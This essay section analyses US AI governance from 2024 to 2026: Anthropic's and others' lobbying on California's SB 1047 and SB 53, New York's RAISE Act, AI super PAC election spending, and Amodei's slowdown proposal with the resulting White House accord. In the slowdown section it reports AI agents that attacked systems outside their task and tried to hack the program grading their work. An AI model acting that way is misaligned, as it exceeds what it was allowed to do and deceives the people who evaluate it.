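Anthropic told the Assembly on 23 July that it did not support the bill as it stood. It wanted each company to write and publish its own safety protocol. Under its proposal, the state would punish a company for having no protocol or lying about it and, after a catastrophe, for having a bad one. According to Bustamante, who covered the bill for a European legal newsletter, Wiener amended it substantially on 15 August in response to industry advice. Six days later Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom. In that letter Anthropic (2024) described the new text as halfway between the original and its own proposal, and said the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain.

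| Anthropic's request | Bill after the August amendments |
|---|---|
| Abolish the planned Frontier Model Division, a new state regulator | Abolished, but another agency took over some of its powers |
| Remove the penalty for perjury | Removed |
| Count the quality of a company's protocol when deciding liability | Added |
| Limit enforcement before any harm to missing or false protocols and imminent danger | Much narrower, but the attorney general could still seek court orders |
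| Drop identity checks on large cloud-computing customers | Kept |
| Allow 15 days, not 72 hours, to report a safety incident | Kept at 72 hours |
| Narrow the protection of whistleblowers | Not narrowed |

Anthropic was not solely responsible for the changes it got. Andreessen Horowitz had also attacked the perjury penalty and the division's powers, and Wiener had already told an audience of start-up founders that he was open to dropping the division.

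Some of Anthropic's advice drew on experience that few outsiders had. Its leaders had spent months drafting the company's own safety policy, and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. Anthropic explained that training can last several months, so a developer cannot describe every later test before training begins. It also spotted wording that might have stopped outsiders from testing a model until someone had already tested it. Lawmakers could use these points whatever they thought of Anthropic's motives. Its objection to the 72-hour deadline also came from experience, but a company's wish for more time conflicts with the public's interest in an early warning. Experience with launches is not enough to decide which should prevail.

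Employees also had inside knowledge. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI's governance team, described a 2022 violation of its safety procedures, in which Microsoft gave an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without approval. He thought the bill's whistleblower protections would have prevented the violation or led someone to report it promptly. The Markup observed that Google, Meta and Microsoft said little about those protections in their long letters to lawmakers.

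### The veto

The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate approved the amended text by 30 to 9. Transformer had cited polls in which 77 per cent of Californians supported the bill, though presumably few respondents had read it. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and its allies asked Newsom to veto the bill, arguing that no amendment could fix it. Nancy Pelosi and other members of Congress from California had also urged a veto.

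Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that cost and computing power are poor measures of how dangerous a model is. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as large ones, and that a law that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security". He also criticised the bill for not considering whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and he wanted rules based on evidence about where the technology was heading.

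His point about small models supports widening the law as much as it supports rejecting it. The complaint about high-risk settings resembles the argument OpenAI and IBM had made for regulating uses instead of models. Regulating uses works for hiring software, but someone who uses a general-purpose model to design a weapon will not declare a high-risk use.

Newsom vetoed the bill, as OpenAI wanted, but rejected the company's main argument. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. He may have cared more about the state's economy than about anyone's letter. His veto message mentions that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and earlier in the year he had warned lawmakers against overregulating.

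California acted on other AI risks during the long fight over SB 1047. Newsom said that in the previous 30 days he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known dangers of AI.

### SB 53 and the duty to disclose

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for a better approach. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047, was one of the group's three leaders. In June 2025 the group recommended transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protections and independent evaluation. It compared AI with tobacco, whose makers had concealed what they knew about lung cancer, and argued that frontier companies know more than anyone else about the risks of their own models. The group saw this as a reason to make companies disclose what they know, whereas in the expertise claim it is a reason to give executives a say.

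Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed much of this advice. A developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations and has annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. It must also publish a report with each new model. It has 15 days to report a serious safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The state does not prescribe what the framework must contain, and the bill has no equivalent of SB 1047's ban on releasing dangerous models.

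The table compares the bill as it stood in July 2025, including changes the Assembly committee proposed that month, with the text that became law.

| Provision | July 2025 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries that count as catastrophic | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Annual revenue above which the full duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
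| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million |
| Theft of a model's weights | Developer must report it | Developer must report it only if someone dies or is injured |
| Risk assessments of models used inside the company | Published | Confidential summary sent to the state |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | No |

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists all these changes except the casualty threshold among those made "to address opposition concerns". The registered opponents were business groups, including the Chamber of Progress, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce. OpenAI, Google and Meta are not listed as supporters or opponents, but they may not have needed to register a position, because trade associations could press for changes without any one company opposing a safety bill in its own name.

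OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August 2025, asking California to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law lets state officials accept federal rules that are at least as strict, which is part of what OpenAI wanted.

The experts' report, which the industry did not write, offers a rough standard of the public interest. By that standard, dropping the audits made the law worse, since the experts had emphasised independent evaluation. But the experts had also warned against exempting developers because of their size, and lawmakers kept that exemption even though trade associations objected to it too. Dropping the audits looks like weak capture in Moss and Carpenter's sense, because the industry made the law less demanding without making it worthless.

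Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. The law resembles the plan Anthropic had proposed the year before, with company-written protocols, penalties for dishonesty, a 15-day deadline and no protection for contractors. Anthropic told lawmakers that the requirements would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". The congressional staffer Wei and colleagues interviewed had described this kind of request.

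Anthropic had called liability for catastrophes the core of its 2024 plan, but SB 53 left it out. Amodei had warned Newsom that if a law only required transparency, a company could declare very weak safety practices and face little more than public disapproval. Under SB 53, the state can fine a company for breaking its own safety framework, but a company can lower its risk of a fine by promising little.

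The Senate gave SB 53 final approval on 13 September by 29 votes to 8, and it became law on 29 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that the law deals with catastrophe rather than bias, misinformation or privacy. Even so, the bill's supporters included California's federation of labour unions, Common Sense Media and several children's groups. They evidently did not think the law would get in the way of their other work.

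### Where the figure of 50 came from

The final text in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Companies must plan for such incidents, and the law applies even if nobody has been hurt.

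SB 1047 referred to mass casualties without giving a number. A July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) gives SB 53's threshold as more than 100 people, and New York's legislature had also used 100 in a bill it passed that June. By 5 September, Wiener's figure was 50. The committee does not explain who asked for the change. The business groups probably did not, because a lower threshold brings more risks under the law. Anthropic reused the figure of 50 in a draft federal bill in October 2026.

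Lawmakers lowered the casualty threshold but also narrowed the kinds of incident that count, so the law became narrower for cyberattacks, at least. In July the definition covered a model that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The final text covers only cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal used a model to help disable a hospital network and 120 patients died, the July definition would have covered that risk. The final one generally does not, because a person directed the attack.

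### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Its Assembly sponsor was Alex Bores, whose later campaign for Congress became a target of industry spending. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December on the condition that legislators amend it, as the law firm Davis Polk explains. In *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Andrews attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, which clashed with sponsors who wanted stronger safeguards.

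The original Act covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power. The amendment replaced that test with California's, which is $500 million in annual revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million, and the fine for later ones fell from $30 million to $3 million, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. The original fines matched those SB 1047 would have imposed for a model that used $100 million of computing power.

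Bores and his allies kept some of what they wanted. Hochul reportedly preferred a flat $1 million fine. New York also kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which Anthropic had opposed in California, and created an office in its financial regulator to administer the law. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026).

Matching California's law lets companies prepare much the same documents for both states, but it also meant that concessions made to business groups in Sacramento weakened New York's law. A well-funded laboratory with a very powerful model but no product to sell escapes the heavier duties under a revenue test. The original test would have covered it because of its spending on computing power.

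### Attempts to override the states

Opponents of state AI laws also sought preemption, a federal law that would override those laws. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for federal protection from the growing number of state bills. In May the House of Representatives put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws into President Trump's budget bill. Amodei opposed the moratorium in the *New York Times*, calling it too blunt.

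The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium. Opposition to the moratorium was weaker than the vote suggests, because its main champion, Senator Ted Cruz, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. Still, many Republicans wanted their states to keep control, and companies that favoured preemption could not persuade them otherwise.

President Trump then acted without Congress, issuing an executive order in December 2025 that threatened states with lawsuits and announced support for a "minimally burdensome" national policy, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, since that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order.

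### Sacks accuses Anthropic

On 14 October 2025, two weeks after SB 53 became law, David Sacks accused Anthropic of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks, a venture capitalist, was then President Trump's AI adviser. He was responding to an essay in which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had argued that some fear of AI was appropriate. Sacks also said the company was principally responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was hurting start-ups.

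Amodei replied a week later that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so the company had no reason to harm them. He pointed out that SB 53 exempted companies with revenue below $500 million from its main requirements. He also said Anthropic would prefer a single federal standard.

The text of the law mostly supports Amodei. A start-up that builds an app on someone else's model has no duties under SB 53, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms that the same is true in New York. A start-up that fine-tunes a large open-source model is covered in California only if it uses more than 10^26 operations itself. One that trains a frontier model from scratch must report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and publish a short report with facts such as the model's release date, languages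 and intended uses. Meeting these requirements costs little compared with training the model.

Anthropic's own requests do not fit Stigler's theory well. In 2024 it asked that officials be allowed to raise SB 1047's thresholds, which would have exempted more developers. The request that best fits Sacks's accusation came from SB 53's critics. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and another trade association complained that the bill did not cover small developers, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small company can build a risky model. Their concern may have been sincere, since Newsom and his experts had made a similar point, but covering small developers would also have made the bill harder to pass.

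Sacks also exaggerated Anthropic's part in state regulation. Wiener wrote SB 53, and three advocacy groups sponsored it. Most state AI laws concern present harms, such as those from companion chatbots, rather than the catastrophes Anthropic warns about.

Anthropic stood to gain from SB 53 because the law requires competitors to do what Anthropic already did. Anthropic told lawmakers that without a law, companies might cut back their safety work to compete. But these competitors are large companies with revenue above $500 million, not start-ups, and Anthropic has the same duties under the law.

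The history of these laws looks more like corrosive capture, in which companies press for weaker rules, than an attempt to keep out newcomers. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue. The EU's AI Act allows a fine of up to 3 per cent, or $15 million, for the same company.

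## Lobbying and election spending in the United States, 2025–2026

In August 2025, two months after New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a group of technology investors and executives launched a super PAC called Leading the Future. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Leading the Future followed the model of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as building a huge fund, punishing candidates who favour unwelcome regulation and rewarding allies in both parties.

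A rival network, Public First, followed a few months later. The table lists the main known donors to each network. The figures for Leading the Future come from federal filings, as reported in Sataua's *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (2026). Sledge reports Amodei's donation, and Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) reports Anthropic's.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
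|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and one national rulebook | Stronger safeguards |
| Main known donors | Marc Andreessen, $25 million; Ben Horowitz, $25 million; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million | Anthropic, $20 million; Dario Amodei, $1 million |
| Arm for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Arm for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |

Andreessen and Horowitz founded the venture capital firm that fought SB 1047, and Greg Brockman is OpenAI's president. The Brockmans gave as individuals. Anthropic gave as a company to a non-profit linked to Public First, on condition that the non-profit did not spend the money on elections. That condition may matter less than it seems, because paying for a group's policy work can free other donors' money for campaigns.

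Both networks say they support some regulation. Leading the Future argues that Congress should take the lead, according to *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026). Much of the dispute is therefore about whether federal law should preempt state laws such as the RAISE Act.

Leading the Future, a super PAC that favours light regulation, said in April 2026 that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). But by late June, super PACs that favour light regulation had spent $22 million, less than the nearly $28 million spent by those that favour safety rules, according to figures in Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026).

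### The race in New York's 12th District

Alex Bores, the state assemblyman who co-wrote the RAISE Act, ran in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress. Leading the Future paid for advertisements against him. Bores warned that such spending would deter other lawmakers from regulating AI. Groups partly funded by Anthropic then spent even more to support him.

Published totals for the race range from about $18 million to more than $40 million, mostly because they count different groups.

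| Source | Against Bores | For Bores | Total | What the total covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | $7.6 million | Over $10 million | About $18 million | AI groups, six days before the vote |
| Sledge | Not separated | Not separated | $21.3 million | The two networks |
| Sataua | $8.1 million | About $15 million | About $23 million | The two networks |
| Rogelberg | $8 million | $19 million | $27 million | Leading the Future and all pro-safety super PACs |
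| Sataua | Not separated | Not separated | Over $40 million | All outside money |

Rogelberg's figure for Bores's side is about $4 million higher than Sataua's. Most of the difference is probably money from Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, who had separately pledged $3.5 million. The total of more than $40 million also includes spending by groups with no connection to AI. Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York, gave $10 million to support Bores's main opponent, Micah Lasher.

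Sledge and Sataua differ by almost $2 million on how much the same two networks spent. If Leading the Future spent $8.1 million, Sledge's total leaves $13.2 million for Public First, not $15 million. Sledge and Sataua may have used filings from different dates or counted different kinds of expense. By either figure, Public First spent at least one and a half times as much as Leading the Future.

Lasher won on 23 June with 39 per cent of the vote, and Bores came second. Leading the Future had opposed Bores, but he had far more AI money behind him than against him, and Lasher was the favourite. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and after winning he pledged to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores. He told the companies that on protecting children, jobs and the environment "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". The result was not a clear victory for Leading the Future, because Bores,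 an author of an AI law, lost to another supporter of regulation.

Public First did not get what it wanted either. Adam Kovacevich, founder of the trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that Public First's backers had hoped to be able to say they had elected a vocal champion of AI regulation. Kovacevich was not neutral, since his group had opposed California's SB 53, but his description is consistent with Public First's spending.

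### What other politicians may have learned

Molly White, a writer who tracks political spending by technology companies, told NPR before the vote that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law. She said a major purpose of the super PACs was to send a message to other candidates (Michigan Public, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026). Kovacevich similarly said that Leading the Future was warning politicians not to lead a push for regulation without the industry's input, while Public First was promising to support those who did.

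If the warning worked, it would be an example of the hidden kind of power that Bachrach and Baratz described, and its effect would not show up in the election results. But a legislator who followed the New York race would have learned that writing an AI safety law can attract at least $13 million in support as well as $8 million in attacks.

State legislators kept passing AI laws, but hardly any were frontier safety laws like the one Bores wrote. Possible reasons include fear of Leading the Future, President Trump's threat to sue states, and the fact that California and New York had already acted.

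Bores thought the attacks had backfired. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) quotes him as saying that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". If he was right, Leading the Future drew attention to a subject that it would have preferred Congress to settle quietly. The effect on voters was probably small, since a survey by Blue Rose Research found that AI had gained importance faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39.

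### Advertisements about other things

In the Texas primaries in March, American Mission helped three Republicans who supported AI win their nominations. By late February, the group had spent about $747,000 on advertising for one of them, Gober, nearly half of all advertising on his behalf, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The advertisements promoted the candidates without explicitly mentioning AI.

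Such a campaign can help a friendly candidate, but a victory doesn't show what voters think of AI regulation. The campaign also has little to do with the other two claims about company leaders, because advertisements that never mention AI neither distract people with talk of extinction nor give lawmakers technical knowledge.

Heavy spending did not always produce clear wins. AI and cryptocurrency groups spent nearly $20 million on the Illinois primaries that month, and Fortune (2026) wrote that they "spent big and lost often". In North Carolina, Public First had spent $1.6 million supporting Representative Valerie Foushee, who led by only about 1,000 votes at the end of election night.

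The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, by Sledge's count, and then became much more cautious. By late October, only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and held $34 million in cash. Rick Claypool of the campaign group Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public despised data centre construction.

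### The November results

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the election cycle. Their largest bet in a competitive general election was on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. American Mission and a super PAC that favours data centres, Building the Future, spent $4.8 million to support her. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1 per cent to 46.7.

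White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, puts the AI money behind Graham at nearly $4.1 million for the primary runoff and the general election. The larger sum may therefore include spending before the runoff.

The table shows how the two networks fared in seven of the closer races. The figures for North Carolina, Alabama and Colorado come from White, and the rest come from Sataua.

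| Network | Race | Position | Spending | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future and ally | South Carolina Senate | For Darline Graham (R) | $4.8 million | Lost |
| Leading the Future | Montana 1st District | For Aaron Flint (R) | $590,000 | Lost |
| Leading the Future | North Carolina 1st District | For Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary | $509,000 | Won primary, lost seat |
| Leading the Future | Florida 25th District | For Jared Moskowitz (D) | $260,000 | Won |
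| Public First | Alabama 2nd District | For Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | $960,000 | Won primary, lost seat |
| Public First | Florida 25th District | For Scott Singer (R) | $857,000 | Lost |
| Public First | Colorado 8th District | Against Gabe Evans (R) | $600,000 | Evans lost |
| Public First | Nebraska Senate | For Pete Ricketts (R) | $274,000 | Won |

Leading the Future got the result it wanted in one of these four races, and Public First did in two. Florida's was the only race in the table in which the two networks backed opposing candidates. Leading the Future, which wants lighter rules, supported the Democrat there. A third group, Alliance for a Better Future, backed Republican Senate candidates in Michigan, Maine, Iowa and Kansas, all of whom lost.

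These results are sometimes mixed up with those of the cryptocurrency industry. White reported that, in the competitive races called by the following morning, the two industries had together spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. But cryptocurrency groups spent more than $64 million of the losing-side total in a single Senate race in Ohio, so the totals show little about the AI industry's results.

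### Why a win rate proves so little

White calls one common tactic "back the winners". A super PAC spends fairly small sums supporting candidates who are almost certain to win, partly to buy or reward loyalty and partly to improve its record. If it backs 20 candidates who each have a 95 per cent chance of winning, it should expect 19 victories even if its advertisements change no votes. Leading the Future eventually spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). A high success rate there would mainly show that it chose candidates who were already likely to win.

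Close races are a better test of whether money moves votes, but a poor test of how many it moves. Graham lost by 4.4 points. If the $4.8 million gained her two points, she would have lost by 6.4 without it, and the outcome would have been the same. Most of the losing candidates in the table were also Republicans, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress that year. Voters may have rejected these candidates for reasons unrelated to AI.

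AI companies and executives also give to candidates who are expected to win without their help. Citation Needed's *Elections*, a page of White's spending tracker, lists their direct contributions to candidates whose races attracted no AI super PAC money. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, received $104,300, and Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, received $108,887. Both held seats that forecasters rated as solid, so the donors presumably gave to gain goodwill or access rather than to change the result.

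Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) argues that political spending by the AI industry affects who can run for office and what officials do once elected. It estimates that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and to groups that hide their donors. The Center campaigns for limits on political spending, and its estimate doesn't measure how much the money influenced elections or officials. A proper test would compare votes on AI bills by members of Congress who received AI money with votes by similar members who did not. That test will have to wait for the new Congress, which meets in January 2027.

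### Federal lobbying

Companies also pay lobbyists to talk directly to members of Congress and officials. The Project On Government Oversight's investigation *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026. That was 22 per cent more than in the second quarter and nearly 60 per cent more than a year earlier. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in the first nine months of 2026.

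Figures for individual companies come from other reports. *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, digi.no's Norwegian summary of a Financial Times article, covers the first half of the year. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) gives Meta's figure for the third quarter.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Federal lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | January to June | $2.22 million |
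| Anthropic | January to June | $3.53 million |
| Microsoft | January to June | About $5 million |
| Google | January to June | About $6.5 million |
| Meta | July to September | $5.9 million |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together | July to September | About $7.5 million |

OpenAI nearly doubled its lobbying spending and Anthropic nearly tripled its own, while Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in earlier years. The two younger companies were catching up with the older ones, which had long had a lobbying presence.

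The figures are not fully consistent across sources. POGO's totals imply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $11 million in the first half of the year. Subtracting the amounts in the table for OpenAI and Anthropic leaves more than $5 million for Nvidia. Yet *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reported that Anthropic alone spent more than Nvidia in the second quarter. The sources may treat fees to outside lobbying firms differently. Spending clearly rises in all of them, but subtraction is an unreliable way to calculate Nvidia's share.

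Anthropic supported SB 53 and helped to fund Public First, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, was wrong when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Anthropic's extra lobbying may have pushed for stricter rules than Meta's. Lobbying is also the only kind of spending here that could give lawmakers technical knowledge, but the totals don't show what the lobbyists told them.

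### The Brockmans and MAGA Inc.

Greg and Anna Brockman gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., President Trump's super PAC. Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026) identifies Greg Brockman as the super PAC's largest donor that year. The couple also gave $25 million to Leading the Future, bringing their total to $50 million, more than OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent on federal lobbying in almost three years.

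*How MAGA Inc. raised so much money* (Crosby and Sims, 2026) reports that the super PAC MAGA Inc. has raised over $400 million since Trump returned to office, and that many large donors were seeking favourable treatment from his administration or had recently received it. Trump cannot run for president again, so the donors are not paying to re-elect him. He has described the fund as "my money that I control", although the law forbids him to control it directly.

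In December of the same year, Trump signed the order that threatened states over their AI laws. The order suited Leading the Future, but its timing is weak evidence that the gift caused it, because Trump had already rescinded Biden's order on AI and David Sacks was advising him. The Brockmans did have access to Trump. InternetUA's *Дружина співзасновника OpenAI стала одним із найбільших спонсорів Республіканської партії* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Vanity Fair article, reports that they attended a private dinner with him at his Florida club in October.

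The donations also caused problems for OpenAI. By June 2026, the organisers of a boycott said that 700,000 people had pledged to cancel ChatGPT. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman later told staff he had no plans to give Leading the Future a second $25 million, and called the matter "so much of a distraction". Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left after the election.

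## The September 2026 call for a slowdown and the White House accord

On 12 September 2026, seven weeks before the midterm elections, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. Altman and Musk agreed within days that development should slow. President Trump disagreed, but on 29 September he signed a voluntary safety accord with six companies. The episode is a good test of whether company leaders influence AI governance, because the heads of three rival companies publicly asked for much the same thing and the government responded in less than three weeks.

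Amodei did not sign the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, and he still thinks a pause made little sense then. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, so researchers would have had little to study. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that current models can teach researchers a great deal about what goes wrong, and that an extra year or two spent on alignment, the work of making models behave as their developers intend, could greatly reduce the danger.

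Two developments had changed Amodei's mind. The first was that, since roughly the summer, AI had been speeding up the development of its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

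That would far exceed SB 53's catastrophic-harm threshold but would not be extinction. So Amodei's main example was a nearer-term danger than the one in the 2023 statement he signed, and it started from something that had already happened.

Others at Anthropic had spoken out before him. Quartz (2026) reported that co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research arm, called in June for a mechanism that would let companies and governments jointly slow or pause development. An Anthropic researcher had also recently resigned, warning of the threat to humanity, according to the Associated Press report *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026).

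### What Amodei proposed

The first step of Amodei's plan was to place outside evaluators inside each frontier company. A team from an organisation such as METR, which tests frontier models, would get ongoing "employee-like access", which according to ABC News means offices, access badges and company laptops. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess both the finished models and how the company trained them. Amodei took the idea partly from banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, whatever its competitors did, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, described the access as permanent.

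The evaluators matter to the rest of the plan because a company will not slow down for long if it suspects its rivals are cheating. Amodei wanted frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of "unchecked AI progress". He noted that some of this coordination would be legally difficult and would need government support. Antitrust law exists partly to stop competitors from agreeing to hold back their products.

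He also wanted democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones, China above all. ABC News lists three levels of ambition, from the most feasible to the least:

1. A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons.
2. Tests before release for risks such as cyberattacks, possibly through a global standards body.
3. A "speed limit" on AI that can develop improved versions of itself.

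Amodei argued that a country would lose little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent. The comparison is reassuring about the balance of power but less so about enforcement, because the speed of research inside a data centre is much harder to see from outside than a missile silo, which a satellite can photograph. Amodei acknowledged that verification would be a serious problem.

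### What Altman and Musk promised

Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would adopt them too. He welcomed a federal framework of safety standards, but said the company did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Musk said development needed to slow down, and *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes Musk's response to Amodei's plan as favourable. ABC News reports no promise from Musk comparable to Altman's, and no figure from Altman, Musk or Amodei for how much he would slow his own company.

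This was a large change for Altman, who sixteen months earlier had asked the Senate for regulation that "does not slow us down". The incident at his own company and public anger at AI companies are two obvious reasons for the change.

### Trump and Congress

Trump pushed back in many posts on Truth Social. Leavy (2026) took his side in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Amodei answers the argument about China by saying that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and can restrain China by other means. He supports three bills for that purpose, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, and wants to keep American export controls. These measures would make a slowdown safer for the United States, but they would also protect Anthropic from Chinese competitors.

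When China's president, Xi Jinping, visited in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei (2026) applauded this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. But on 2 October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had turned down broader cooperation.

Congress was divided. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, appeared with Trump and the chief executives when they presented the accord. After the Democrats' victory in November, Lotz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that calls for new restrictions on AI development were building. Politicians in Washington were still arguing over preemption.

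Some of the lawmakers who vote on AI executives' proposals had grown tired of hearing from them. On 24 October Axios ran an article headlined "Washington's message to AI execs: please shut up".

### What the companies signed

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI signed the accord. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* gives its title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and concludes that the United States will stick to self-regulation. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists the accord's four layers: safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards. The accord left room for later federal legislation.

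The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters report, gives the most specific account of the accord's terms. The companies agreed to work with independent auditors to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. They also promised to work to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Trump likened the document to a constitution, although it has no legal force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

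The table sets Amodei's proposals beside the reported terms of the accord.

| Amodei's proposal | Reported terms of the accord |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with ongoing, employee-like access | Independent auditors, with no mention of employee-like access |
| Common safety standards among companies | Shared promises on controls, monitoring, audits and board oversight |
| Limits on the rate of progress | None |
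| A ban on using AI for biological weapons, agreed between states | None |
| International testing before release | None |
| An international speed limit on self-improving AI | None |

Amodei later wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators, but the similarity is fairly loose. An embedded evaluator with an employee's access is more likely than an auditor examining a finished model to learn that a team skipped a safety check during training. The auditors also test only whether a system works as its designers intended, and such a system can still do harm. For example, a companion chatbot designed to keep teenagers talking late into the night would pass.

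By Dahl's measure, Amodei got part of the step that companies could take on their own, but nothing on the speed of progress, where he had said they would need the government's help. His presence at the signing may even have weakened his case for stronger rules, since Trump could now call a document signed by Anthropic "a form of protection".

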